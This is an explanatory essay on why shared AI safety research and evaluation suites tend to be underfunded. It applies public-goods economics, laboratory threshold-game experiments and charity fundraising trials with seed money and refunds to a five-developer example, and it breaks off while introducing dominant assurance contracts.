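# Funding shared AI safety research and evaluation infrastructure as a public good

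## Why shared safety work tends to be underfunded

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or unintended behaviour. Developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, do much of it. Universities, charities and government institutes also contribute, as do evaluators, the outside bodies that test developers' models or examine their safety practices. Much of this work is reusable. A training method that one company publishes can work at another, as can a test suite (a set of tasks or questions, with scoring rules, that measures what a model can or will do) and the datasets and software behind it.

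Safety work is harder to fund than to share, because a company that contributed nothing to a free test suite can run it just as well as the company that funded it. Economists have studied goods like this since the 1950s, mostly using examples such as national defence and clean air. Their basic prediction is that people who decide separately how much to contribute will pay for too little of such goods.

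### Public goods, club goods and free riding

A public good is one that a party can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier has no practical way to withhold from those who did not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual example of national defence, since an army that protects one resident also protects the neighbours. A club good can also serve many users at little extra cost, but its supplier can exclude non-payers, as a subscription journal does. Food and clothes are private goods, since one person's use leaves less for others and the seller can withhold them.

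Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. The economist Tyler Cowen's *Public Goods* gives the example of a fireworks show worth ten dollars to everyone in town. People can watch from their windows, so few will buy a ticket, and the show may never happen even though the town wants it. Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* states the conditions more precisely: what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member's own contribution probably costs it more than it gets back, and its choice has little effect on what the others do. A developer deciding whether to contribute to an open test suite probably meets the first two. The third is less certain, because the leading developers are few and watch one another closely.

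Some real items from AI safety sort as follows.

| Item | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method (a way of training a model to act as its makers intend) | No | No | Public good |
| Open evaluation software | No | No | Public good |
| A secret test set | Hardly | Yes | Club good |
| A private audit report on one developer | No | Yes | Club good, often with very few members |
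| Computing time, or a researcher's working week | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Most of these labels depend on somebody's decision. The holder of a secret test set could publish it, though it would then lose much of its value as a test. *Sustaining Scholarly Infrastructures through Collective Action* (Neylon, 2017) describes a plant-genetics database, the Arabidopsis Information Resource, that was free to all until the US National Science Foundation withdrew its funding. The database then let each internet address read 75 pages a month and charged heavier users for more. A safety project could do the same, but in safety work, excluding a developer can also harm other people, because a developer without access to a good safety method may still release models that are less safe.

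Open software is free to copy, but developers have to write it, fix it and keep it working with each new model, and they have limited time for this.

### Five developers and one test suite

Suppose five developers of equal size could all use the same test suite. It costs $50m to build and is worth $20m to each of them, or $100m in total. No developer would build it alone, since that would mean spending $50m to get $20m.

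Now suppose they set up a non-threshold fund, which spends whatever it receives, so that each contribution buys a little more of the suite. Each dollar contributed produces two dollars of value, spread evenly over the five developers, so the contributor gets back 40 cents. Economists call the amount one contributor gets back from each unit it pays into a non-threshold fund the per-capita return. If a developer pays in *c* and the fund collects *C* in total, the developer's net gain is 0.4 × *C* − *c*. With five members, a contribution leaves the payer worse off but the group better off whenever the per-capita return is between one-fifth and 1, as it is for the suite at 0.4.

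The table shows what happens if each developer either pays $10m, an equal share, or pays nothing.

| Developers paying $10m | Money in the fund | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50m | +$10m | – |
| 4 | $40m | +$6m | +$16m |
| 3 | $30m | +$2m | +$12m |
| 2 | $20m | −$2m | +$8m |
| 1 | $10m | −$6m | +$4m |
| 0 | $0 | – | $0 |

Each developer is $6m better off keeping its $10m, whatever the other four do. If all five reason this way, the fund stays empty and each forgoes a $10m gain. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, puts it, such underinvestment happens "even when all parties recognize the collective benefits".

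The example assumes that half a suite is worth half as much as a whole one. If a partial suite were useless, one contributor's payment could decide whether the others' money achieved anything, which would change the incentives. The example also assumes that developers value the suite equally. A company that valued it at $60m would get $1.20 of value for each dollar it spent and might build the suite alone. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, derives the general result: when only the sum of efforts counts, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. That participant stops when another unit of effort would cost it more than it would gain, ignoring the benefit to the others. In Varian's model, adding identical participants doesn't change the amount they provide, but it raises the amount worth providing.

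### Benefits to rivals and benefits to the public

All of the $100m in the example goes to developers. In practice, safety work also benefits people who neither build nor buy AI models, which creates a separate problem.

A different suite, also costing $50m, might test for harms to outsiders and be worth $5m to each of the five developers and $200m to the public. The developers would gain only $25m in total, so they would not build it even if a binding agreement among them all prevented free riding. For it to be built, someone else would have to pay, or the law would have to make the harms expensive for the developers.

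The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harms of this second sort. When an AI system helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent, the harm falls on that person, who is usually not the developer's customer. Companies also have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to laboratories racing under a common risk of disaster. Each added laboratory lowers the share of the risk that any one of them takes into account.

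Markets pay for some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Safety training by the supplier helps every agency, while an agency's own extra training helps only that agency. The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer costly accidents takes business from its rivals. The supplier may invest too little, because it earns its return through access fees negotiated with each agency, and those fees might not cover the full gain from its work. The model covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. For the errors it covers, it suggests that the shortfall is less in safety work generally than in the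 shared work every firm relies on.

Basic research is probably the most underfunded. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that exploratory safety research has large upfront fixed costs and that much of the benefit spills over to others, which is the standard case for public research grants. Inferring underfunding from these incentives is fairly safe, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

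### Total effort, best effort and the weakest participant

How much free riding matters depends on how separate efforts combine, which Varian illustrates with city walls. In a total-effort good, the sum of all efforts counts, as when the strength of a single wall depends on everyone's labour. A test suite is roughly like this, since more money buys more tasks. In a best-effort good, only the largest effort counts, as when a city has several walls and its safety depends on the highest. A breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, would be a best-effort good because once one team has it, other teams' attempts add little. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016) puts the technical problems of aligning very advanced AI in this class, along with defending the Earth from asteroids. In a weakest-participant good,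 the smallest effort counts, because attackers climb the wall where it is lowest. Monitoring for dangerous AI development works this way if a project in one unwatched country can endanger all the others. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that underprovision tends to be milder than usual for weakest-participant goods and worse for best-effort goods, and the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported this.

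The result for weakest-participant goods is mild because a participant who slacks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it cannot free-ride on the others. But in Varian's model the participant with the least to gain per unit of cost sets the level for all, and when costs differ, reliability falls as more participants join. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), on interacting AI agents, concludes that compliance by the major actors is not enough. Five leading developers could pool money for a test suite or a research bet, but the same pool would do little for a weakest-participant good unless some of it reached whoever was furthest behind.

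### Where the label fits badly

The most direct treatment of the subject is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025), by sixteen researchers at institutions including the University of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Tsinghua University. The paper concludes, with qualifications, that AI safety is a good whose benefits reach the whole world, like a stable climate or disease control. Knowledge of how to make models safe tends to spread, though patents or secrecy can delay it, and safer systems protect people far from where they were built. Companies pay for safety measures themselves but cannot capture all the benefit.

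People who call AI safety a public good mean different things by the term. Of four international statements from 2024, one treated safety protocols and verification methods as the good, another scientific knowledge, and a third the capacity to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included several of these. Anyone raising money would need to decide which of them to fund.

Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that safety work is not a pure public good. Its inputs, such as computing power, funding and specialised staff, are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. Governments may keep safety tools private for strategic advantage. Much safety research also improves what models can do, so a developer or country that shares it may be helping a competitor. Blomquist and colleagues count monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident-response procedures and shutdown mechanisms among the work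 that is clearly separable from making models more capable. They judge alignment research, reliability improvements and "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems too capable or too numerous for people to check directly) to be closely tied to it. On that reading, test suites are a better candidate for shared funding than much alignment research, although evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning are also judged to be closely tied to capabilities.

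Their other worries are about how the label could affect those who adopt it. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could weaken the case for holding the few companies and states that build advanced AI accountable for it. Developers may spend less on safety research if they expect to give away the results. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements written elsewhere will slow their development. The accountability worry seems the most serious for a shared fund, because a developer could pay its $10m, cite the payment as evidence that it takes safety seriously, and still leave its own models poorly tested.

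### Olson's three ways out

The economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) the conditions under which groups manage to pay for shared goods despite these obstacles. Neylon reduces them to three routes and applies them to the databases, archives and identifier systems that researchers rely on.

The simplest way to fund shared work is to make people contribute. Taxes work this way, and so do closed union shops, where every worker in a company must join the union. In research, funding agencies set aside part of their budgets for shared databases before awarding the rest as grants. For AI, compulsion could mean a levy on developers, or the mandatory insurance that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses, under which developers or their insurers would have to help pay for joint safety research.

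Another way to fund shared work is to offer a private benefit to those who pay. Publishers join Crossref because only members can assign its permanent identifiers to their articles. Their fees also support a largely open catalogue of bibliographic data. Addgene, a non-profit store of DNA materials, charges researchers for physical samples of known quality while maintaining a central collection. An AI equivalent might give paying developers early results, technical help or a say in what to test next, while keeping the evaluation suite open to all.

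The remaining route is a group small enough to bargain. Europe PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical papers, began with a few British funders led by the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council. By 2016 it had 27 funders, who contributed according to their size. Neylon's best evidence on group size is the contrast between Crossref and ORCID, which issues identifiers for individual researchers. Between five and nine publishers dominate scholarly publishing, and a small number of them could set up Crossref largely by deciding to. ORCID needed a wider and more varied membership. Publishers paid first, followed by research funders, a larger group. Universities, which number in the thousands and perhaps had the most to gain, paid last, mostly after national bodies began to coordinate them.

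The routes overlap. Funders experience their support for Europe PubMed Central as a bargain they have struck, while researchers whose grants shrink to support it experience it as a tax. Neylon offers the testable prediction that every lasting research infrastructure that is open to all will turn out to rest on one of the three routes or a mixture. His cases cannot test this because he chose them to illustrate the framework. Someone also has to set up the membership body or the levy, and that work is itself a shared good that people would like others to pay for.

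The small-group route looks more promising for AI developers than for thousands of libraries or universities. A handful of companies train the most capable models, about as many as the publishers that set up Crossref, who were also competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research as one way for AI developers to avoid a race to the bottom. In the five-developer example, a contract requiring each developer to pay $10m would fund the shared work and leave each of them $10m better off.

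Negotiations over shared funding can fail because developers can choose not to take part. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, challenged the idea that voluntary agreements reach the best outcome if enforcing them costs nothing. They modelled a decision about whether to take part, followed by bargaining among those who do. In the example, any three developers value the suite at a combined $60m, enough to justify building it. Each would pay about $16.7m and gain $3.3m, while the two that stayed out would gain $20m each. Every developer would rather be one of those two, but if three stay out, the remaining two will not build the suite because they value it at $40m, less than it costs. Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their model ranged from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and that even very small bargaining costs could prevent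 the efficient outcome. Turning the suite into a club good does not necessarily help. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, constructed cases in which some parties do better by skipping the funding stage and negotiating access later.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, ran the two-stage game with real participants. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly when the groups were larger. Letting participants talk beforehand, without binding themselves, did little to get everyone to participate. Companies may do better than experimental subjects because they have lawyers, reputations and long dealings with one another. Still, the finding about non-binding talk gives little reason to expect much from a joint statement that commits nobody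 to pay.

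## Laboratory games with and without a funding threshold

If the five developers in the example care only about their own returns, the fund stays empty. Economists have paid volunteers to play small versions of this game since the late 1970s, and the volunteers usually contribute something. Economists have also tested a simple remedy: announcing a minimum and funding nothing unless contributions reach it. In theory, a minimum changes the incentives considerably. In the laboratory, it sometimes helps and sometimes does real harm, depending largely on how high it is and what happens to the money when a group falls short.

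### The game without a threshold

In the standard game, each member of a small group receives an endowment, a sum of money or points, and privately decides how much of it to put into a group account. Every point in the group account then pays a fixed return to every member, including those who put in nothing. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, used groups of three students with 20 points each and a per-capita return of 0.5. If a player contributes *c* and the group contributes *C* in total, that player's payoff is

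20 − *c* + 0.5 × *C*

The incentives are the same as in the developers' fund. Players who care only about earnings contribute nothing and finish with 20 points each, although they would each finish with 30 if they all contributed everything.

*Matching Contributions and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* summarizes the usual finding that, in games where theory predicts zero contributions, players contribute something but less than would be best for the group, and differ a lot from one another. They typically start by contributing 40 to 60 percent of their endowment. Contributions then fall from round to round, and by the last round about 70 percent of players contribute nothing. A common explanation is that many people are willing to pay as long as others do, and cut back once they notice that others are paying less. Contributions to a shared fund could likewise fall in later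 years, even if the fund reaches its target in the first.

*Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) pooled 27 studies of this game, covering 711 groups, to see what affects the average contribution. Groups contributed more when the per-capita return was higher, when members could talk, and when the same people stayed together. They contributed less when members had unequal endowments or had taken part in such experiments before.

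*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* describes a 1994 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Williams with groups of four to 100 people. At a per-capita return of 0.3, meaning that each dollar contributed paid every member 30 cents, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best outcome than groups of four and ten. At 0.75, size made no significant difference. These results do not clearly contradict Olson's view that small groups find it easier to pay for shared goods, because the design favours large groups. At a return of 0.3, a dollar produces $1.20 of total value in a group of four and $30 in a group of 100. A test suite shared by more developers would also produce more total value, but the developers, unlike the students in the experiment, would not be anonymous and would have to organise themselves.

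### Adding a threshold to the five-developer example

Now suppose the developers' fund has a minimum of $50m, the full cost of the suite, and builds nothing if it collects less. The suite is still worth $20m to each developer. This is the standard threshold game described in Cadsby and Maynes (1999), where members contribute privately and the group gets the good only if the total reaches a stated level.

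What the fifth developer should do now depends on the other four. The table assumes that money above $50m buys nothing extra.

| Paid by the other four in total | Fifth pays $10m, no refund | Fifth pays $10m, full refund if the fund fails | Fifth pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$10m | $0 | $0 |
| $30m | −$10m | $0 | $0 |
| $40m | +$10m | +$10m | $0 |
| $50m | +$10m | +$10m | +$20m |

If the other four have paid $10m each, the fifth is a pivotal contributor, meaning its payment decides whether the fund reaches the threshold. It pays $10m and gets a suite worth $20m. Without the threshold, the same payment would bring it only $4m in benefits. If the others have paid nothing, its $10m achieves nothing because the fund stays below the threshold.

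An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. If all five developers pay $10m, that is an equilibrium, because any developer that withdrew would save $10m and lose $20m. It is also an equilibrium if all five pay nothing, since one developer would have to spend $50m alone to get $20m back. Many unequal splits are equilibria too. For example, if two developers pay $15m each, two pay $10m each and the fifth free rides by paying nothing, none of the payers would gain by withdrawing. The threshold therefore makes free riding riskier but still possible, and it also gives the developers a reason to disagree about how much each should pay.

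Some thresholds come from the good itself, since half a bridge is useless, while others are rules that a fund adopts. Rauchdobler and colleagues point out that an adopted threshold works only if the fund can credibly commit to building nothing when contributions fall short. That may be hard if half of our test suite is worth half as much as the whole. A fund holding $40m could then still produce $80m of value, and the developers would have good reason to ask it to go ahead. But if they expect it to go ahead, no single developer's contribution determines whether anything gets built, and their incentives are the same as in the game without a threshold. The fund's rules would have to prevent its managers from going ahead, for example by having a third party hold the money and requiring it to return the contributions if they fall short.

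### What a refund changes

Returning the money turns each contribution into an assurance contract, a pledge that binds the contributor only if enough others pledge too. Suppose each developer either pays an equal share or pays nothing, and thinks each of the other four will pay with probability *q*, independently of one another. All four then pay with probability *q*⁴. Without a refund, a developer that pays gains $10m if they all pay and loses $10m if any of them doesn't, so paying is worthwhile only if *q*⁴ is above one-half, which requires *q* to be above 84 percent. With half the money back, the possible loss falls to $5m, and *q* must be above 76 percent. With a full refund, a developer loses nothing by paying, so paying is worthwhile if there is any chance that the other four will pay.

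The required confidence also depends on how valuable the suite is and how many developers must pay. Without a refund, 71 percent would be enough if the suite were worth $40m to each of the five. If ten developers each still had to pay $10m for a suite worth $20m to each of them, each would need to be 93 percent sure that each of the others would pay. Feltovich and Grossman (2015) tested a similar game in groups of two to 15 people, with no refund and a threshold that was met only if every member contributed. Larger groups succeeded less often, even though the ratio of total value to cost was the same for every group size.

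Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman worked out much of the theory in 1989. They showed that adding a threshold to a game whose only equilibrium is bad for everyone creates additional equilibria in which everyone is better off. With a full refund, failure is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. A developer that expects the others to pledge nothing loses nothing by pledging $10m anyway, and it gains if they unexpectedly pledge enough to reach the threshold. Bagnoli and Lipman concentrated on equilibria that survive when players allow for a small chance of such surprises. With a refund, the good is funded in all of these equilibria.

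Psychologists who study these games distinguish two reasons for holding back: fear that one's money will be wasted, and greed, the hope that others will cover one's share. A full refund removes the fear but not the greed. A developer that expects the others to pledge $45m needs to pledge only $5m. If all five hold back for the same reason, but only slightly, and pledge $9m each, the fund gets $45m, returns it all, and nobody has a test suite. This failure costs the developers much less than losing their payments would, but nothing in the theory ensures that real groups will avoid it.

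### Step return and success rates

The per-capita return describes a threshold good poorly, because the return is zero until the group reaches the threshold. The economists Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks instead used the step return, which is the group's total value from the good divided by its cost. The five developers together value their suite at $100m and it costs $50m, so the step return is 2. Dividing that by five gives 0.4, the same per-capita return as in the earlier game, but here the developers get that return only if the whole suite is built.

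According to Rauchdobler and colleagues, Croson and Marks reviewed earlier threshold experiments in 2000 and found success rates from 10 to 82 percent, typically around 40 to 60 percent. Groups did better with higher step returns, with refunds and when members could talk to one another. They did worse when they were larger and when each member had to contribute either everything or nothing. The result on talking rests on only two sets of groups from a single 1983 experiment, so I would give it little weight if games without a threshold had not produced a similar finding.

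Croson and Marks also ran their own experiment, comparing low, medium and high step returns with a full refund. As the step return rose, groups contributed more and reached the threshold more often. Contributions rise in a similar way with the per-capita return in games without a threshold. The experiment had only four groups at each level, but several others suggest the same pattern.

Czap and colleagues (2010) found an exception when they raised both the value of the good and the threshold, increasing the step return overall. With half the money refunded on failure, players contributed more but reached the threshold less often. A more valuable project is therefore not always easier to fund. If developers doubled the size of their planned suite and more than doubled its value, the step return would rise, but they might still miss the new target.

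### The same students with and without a threshold

Most experiments use games with a threshold or games without one, but not both, and their payoffs and players differ. Rauchdobler and colleagues compared the two more cleanly by having the same 102 students decide how much to contribute with no minimum and with group minimums of 21, 39 and 57 points. Each group of three held 60 points. The per-capita return was 0.5 throughout, including on points above the minimum. Students learned no results until the end. If a group missed its minimum, some students got no refund, some got half their contribution back and some got all of it back.

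| Group minimum | Average contribution: no refund | Average contribution: full refund | Groups succeeding: no refund | Groups succeeding: full refund | Average payoff: no refund | Average payoff: full refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 9.2 | – | – | 23.2 | 24.6 |
| 21 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 75% | 82% | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| 39 | 12.4 | 14.3 | 58% | 82% | 20.3 | 25.0 |
| 57 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 17% | 55% | 7.9 | 25.4 |

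Higher minimums brought in more money, but often not enough to meet them. With a 57-point minimum and no refund, the average student contributed more than twice as much as with no minimum and finished with 7.9 points, although keeping the whole endowment would have guaranteed 20. With a full refund, the minimum did no harm but had no measurable benefit.

The students' expectations explain much of this. They correctly expected others to contribute more when the minimum was higher, but they overestimated how much others would contribute. With half the money refunded, raising the minimum 2.7-fold, from 21 to 57 points, increased expected contributions 1.6-fold and actual contributions only 1.4-fold, so the success rate fell from 73 to 27 percent. Over half of the students contributed more than would have maximised their earnings given what they expected, so stinginess was not the main problem.

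Each success rate in the table is based on 11 or 12 groups. Different students played under each refund rule, and those offered a full refund contributed more even when there was no minimum and the refund could not matter. They may have been more generous to begin with, in which case the table exaggerates how much refunds raise contributions. The comparison between minimums doesn't have this problem, since the same students faced all of them.

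Contributions and payoffs can be compared across the two kinds of game when the endowments and returns match, as they do here, but success rates cannot, because a fund without a minimum has no target to reach. Contributions alone are also a poor guide, as the 57-point result shows. Games with a single decision don't show how contributions change over time. In the repeated threshold games that Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker ran in 1989, some groups without a full refund drifted towards contributing nothing, while others settled at the threshold. None of the groups with a full refund drifted to zero. The number of groups was small, but the split fits the theory, which allows for both outcomes.

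### Voting on the threshold

A minimum that contributors choose themselves might work better than one imposed on them, because a vote for it could show that a player means to pay. Rauchdobler and colleagues tested this with another 108 students, who voted in groups of three on pairs of minimums and decided what they would contribute under each possible result.

With no refund, only 56 percent of the students voted for a minimum of 21 points over no minimum, and only 31 percent voted for a minimum of 57. Yet in theory, a self-interested player has nothing to lose by voting for a minimum, since nobody should contribute without one. With a full refund, support for the 57-point minimum rose to 64 percent, and that minimum beat every alternative. The students seem to have understood the risk of failure fairly well.

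Votes did carry some information. Each vote for a minimum by another member raised the total a student expected from the other two by 4.5 points and the student's own contribution by 1.8. Students who had voted for the minimum themselves also contributed more. At 57 points, when both other members had voted in favour, supporters contributed 18.2 points on average and opponents 12.1.

These effects were too small to raise earnings above those with imposed minimums, and groups still often missed the higher minimums. The voting version required 18 contribution decisions instead of four, and the added complexity may have reduced its benefits. Even so, the result suggests that if developers voted for a $50m target without committing to pay for it, the vote alone would do little to raise the money.

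### Information, timing and rival projects

Developers would know less about one another than most laboratory players do. Marks and Croson (1999) noted that earlier threshold experiments had given players complete information. They gave players less and found no significant difference in how often groups reached the threshold. This is encouraging for companies that would rather not reveal how much a shared suite is worth to them.

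If everyone knows that a suite costs $50m, payments beyond that total are pointless. If it might cost $40m or $60m, a payment beyond $50m could still decide whether the suite is funded, but any given payment is less certain to do so. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) showed that, for a wide range of cases, greater uncertainty about the cost should raise contributions when the good is valuable enough and lower them when its value is low. The experiment supported this only moderately. McBride also asked players what they believed, and found that their choices did not maximise their expected payoffs given those beliefs.

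Contributions can also depend on what group members learn about each other's payments. IPPSR's *Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, a summary from a policy institute at Michigan State University, describes an experiment in which Croson and Marks compared three ways of reporting contributions to a group. Groups did well when members saw only the total, and also when they saw each contribution and who had made it. They contributed least and coordinated worst when they saw individual amounts without names. Croson and Marks thought that concern for reputation explained the advantage of names. This evidence suggests that a fund that wanted to protect its contributors' privacy would do better to publish only the total than to list individual amounts without names.

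Contributing in turn makes coordination easier, because the last contributor can see how much is still needed. If four developers have publicly paid $10m each, the fifth doesn't have to guess what they will contribute. *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds* (Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf, 2009) found that groups did better when members contributed one after another than when they all contributed at once, whichever refund rule applied. A full refund clearly helped when everyone contributed at once. Contributing in turn still requires someone to go first, which is one reason fundraisers look for seed money.

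Contributors can also miss a funding threshold by splitting their money between rival projects. Suppose two proposed suites cost $50m each and both are worth having. If three developers put $10m each into one and two put $10m each into the other, the funds hold $30m and $20m, and neither suite gets built, even though the developers have paid enough for one. In experiments with several projects and unequally rich players, groups tended to settle on the project the richest member preferred. That player had no better information than the others, but everyone expected everyone else to look to them. A large AI developer or philanthropist could end up choosing what gets funded in the same way, even without seeking that role.

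### A bonus at the threshold

A fund can spend contributions before it reaches its target and still offer an extra benefit for reaching it. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) tested a game in which each contribution brought a steady return, as in the game without a threshold, and the group earned an additional, higher return if it reached a threshold. Almost all groups reached it.

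The experiments also varied what happened to contributions that fell short of the threshold. Automatic refunds raised average contributions only slightly compared with no refunds. Optional refunds, which contributors could choose to take afterward, did relatively poorly. Risk-averse people contributed less overall, but when refunds were possible, more risk-tolerant people cut their contributions relative to the others.

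The five-developer suite shows why this mixture might work without refunds. Suppose every dollar still returns 40 cents to each developer, and completing the $50m suite gives each a further $8m of value, perhaps because the results then cover every major risk and regulators accept them. If the other four have paid $10m each, the fifth gains $2m by paying $10m, because it gets back $4m plus the $8m bonus. If the others have paid nothing, it loses $6m by paying, compared with $10m in the all-or-nothing fund. A refund matters less here because the possible loss is smaller.

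That may be why refunds mattered much less here than in the Innsbruck experiment, though the two differed in other ways. Jacobson and Spraggon also ran an online survey. Respondents saw refunds as desirable for donors but disapproved of donors who took advantage of a threshold, especially when the example was a realistic charity. An optional refund seems to lead contributors to reconsider, so a fund for developers that offered one might lose money it could otherwise have used.

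### From students to companies

The Innsbruck students earned about €10 for 45 minutes and had at most €1.60 at stake in any one decision. They knew exactly what the good was worth, could not talk to each other, and had no future dealings to protect. A developer deciding whether to put $10m into a test suite answers to a board and has only a rough idea of what it will get in return.

Some of these differences should make companies more cooperative than students, and others less. In Zelmer's pooled results, talking and staying in the same group raised contributions, and leading AI developers can do both. But experience with the game and unequal endowments lowered contributions, and companies are experienced negotiators of very different sizes. Some students may also have given out of kindness or confusion, which companies are unlikely to do when they set budgets. The percentages are therefore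 a weak basis for predicting how much developers would pay. The effects of refunds, step returns and high minimums probably carry over better to companies, because they follow from incentives that companies would also face.

Inequality may be the most serious difference. In experiments without refunds, Bernard and colleagues found that groups of identical players reached the threshold 78 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when endowments differed and 53 percent when the good was worth more to some than to others. For three students who need at least 39 points, the obvious split is 13 each, but five developers with different revenues, risks and uses for a test suite have no obvious split. They would have to agree on a formula for their shares before a threshold could help them much.

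## Fundraising with seed money, refunds and refund bonuses

Charities that collect money for a building or a piece of equipment face much the same threshold problem as the five developers. They usually address it with seed money, which they secure and announce before approaching other donors. A 1999 fundraising manual recommends securing 40 to 50 percent of the goal before the public phase begins.

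Suppose a government or charity puts the first $10m into the developers' $50m fund. An equal share falls from $10m to $8m, but it is still an equilibrium for all five developers to pay nothing, because none would spend the remaining $40m on a suite worth $20m to it. Once the seed money passes $30m, less than $20m remains to be raised, and any developer would gain by paying it alone if nobody else did. Enough seed money therefore removes the equilibrium in which nobody gives, a theory the economist James Andreoni worked out in 1998.

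### A mail campaign in Florida

The University of Central Florida let two economists run part of its fundraising campaign for a new environmental policy centre as an experiment. In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) describe writing to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They split the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer.

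The letters differed in how much seed money they announced and in what would happen if the group gave too little. Three groups would get their money back, while for the other three the centre would spend the money on other running costs.

| Seed money | Refund on failure | Still needed | Households giving | Average gift | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $2,700 | 3.4% | $11.88 | $202 |
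| 10% | Yes | $2,700 | 4.0% | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | No | $2,000 | 6.6% | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | Yes | $2,000 | 6.2% | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | No | $1,000 | 8.4% | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | Yes | $1,000 | 8.0% | $44.38 | $1,775 |

Seed money had by far the larger effect. The two groups with 67 percent seed money gave $3,260 in total, nearly six times the $581 from the two groups with 10 percent. More households gave, and the average gift was larger.

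Offering refunds raised total donations by 21 percent, entirely through larger gifts. It made no difference to whether the centre could buy a computer, since both campaigns with 67 percent seed money met their goals and all four with less missed theirs. The centre had to return the money from two failed campaigns, so it kept only $1,775 from the three groups with refunds, compared with $2,492 from the three without. Refunds probably mattered less here than in many laboratory games because a failed campaign did not waste the donors' money even when it offered no refund.

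Andreoni's theory correctly predicts that seed money increases giving, but giving rose steadily with the seed money instead of jumping from nothing to the full target. Seed money also worked about as well with a refund as without, although a refund alone should make the outcome with no giving unstable. The economist Lise Vesterlund has suggested that donors read seed money as a sign of quality. If she is right, an initial $10m from a body that can judge test suites should persuade developers more than the same amount from one that can't.

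Increasing the seed money from $300 to $2,000 per computer brought in about $1,340 more in gifts, which is less than the extra $1,700 of seed money. A fundraiser that supplied the seed money itself would have reached the goal but lost about $360 on the increase.

### Refunds and rebates in Australia

*Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods*, by Donazzan, Erkal and Koh, reports a larger experiment of the same kind, run in 2009 with the Australian charity Life Goes On. The charity ran a telephone counselling service for people affected by serious illness. The researchers wrote to 24,000 households in the state of Victoria, in 12 groups of 2,000, and each group could pay for a $2,000 module of volunteer training. Half the groups started with $1,000 of seed money. Some letters promised a refund if the group fell short, and some also promised a rebate, which returns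 any money above the target in proportion to what each donor gave.

Each row below covers 4,000 households without seed money and 4,000 with it.

| Promise to donors | Households giving, no seed | Total, no seed | Households giving, $1,000 seed | Total, $1,000 seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | $327 | 0.83% | $874 |
| Refund | 0.35% | $580 | 0.90% | $1,181 |
| Refund and rebate | 0.53% | $1,850 | 0.88% | $1,236 |

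Only 150 households gave, and no group reached its target. Seed money again brought in more donors, whatever donors were promised, but it did not make them more generous. Among donors promised both a refund and a bonus, the average gift was $88 without seed money and $35 with it. A refund alone had no statistically significant effect on participation or gift size.

The strong result for the refund and rebate together in the groups without seed money depends on five gifts of between $150 and $500, which made up $1,550 of the $1,850 donated. Donazzan and colleagues think these gifts are very unlikely to be outliers, since they were almost a quarter of the donations by number in those groups and no other group had a gift above $100. Still, five donors are weak evidence for a general claim about rebates. The suggested explanation is that promises and seed money both reassure people about an unfamiliar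 charity, so adding one to the other has little effect.

After the charity told donors that their groups had fallen short, two donors offered to pay the whole target amount. They presumably hadn't known how much their money was needed.

### Tabarrok's contract

A refund alone gives contributors no reason to pledge to a campaign they expect to fail. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) proposed paying them if the campaign fails. In a dominant assurance contract, an organiser sets a minimum number of acceptors, *K*. If fewer than *K* people accept, the organiser pays each acceptor a fixed sum, *F*. If *K* or more accept, each acceptor pays a price, *S*, and the organiser produces the good.

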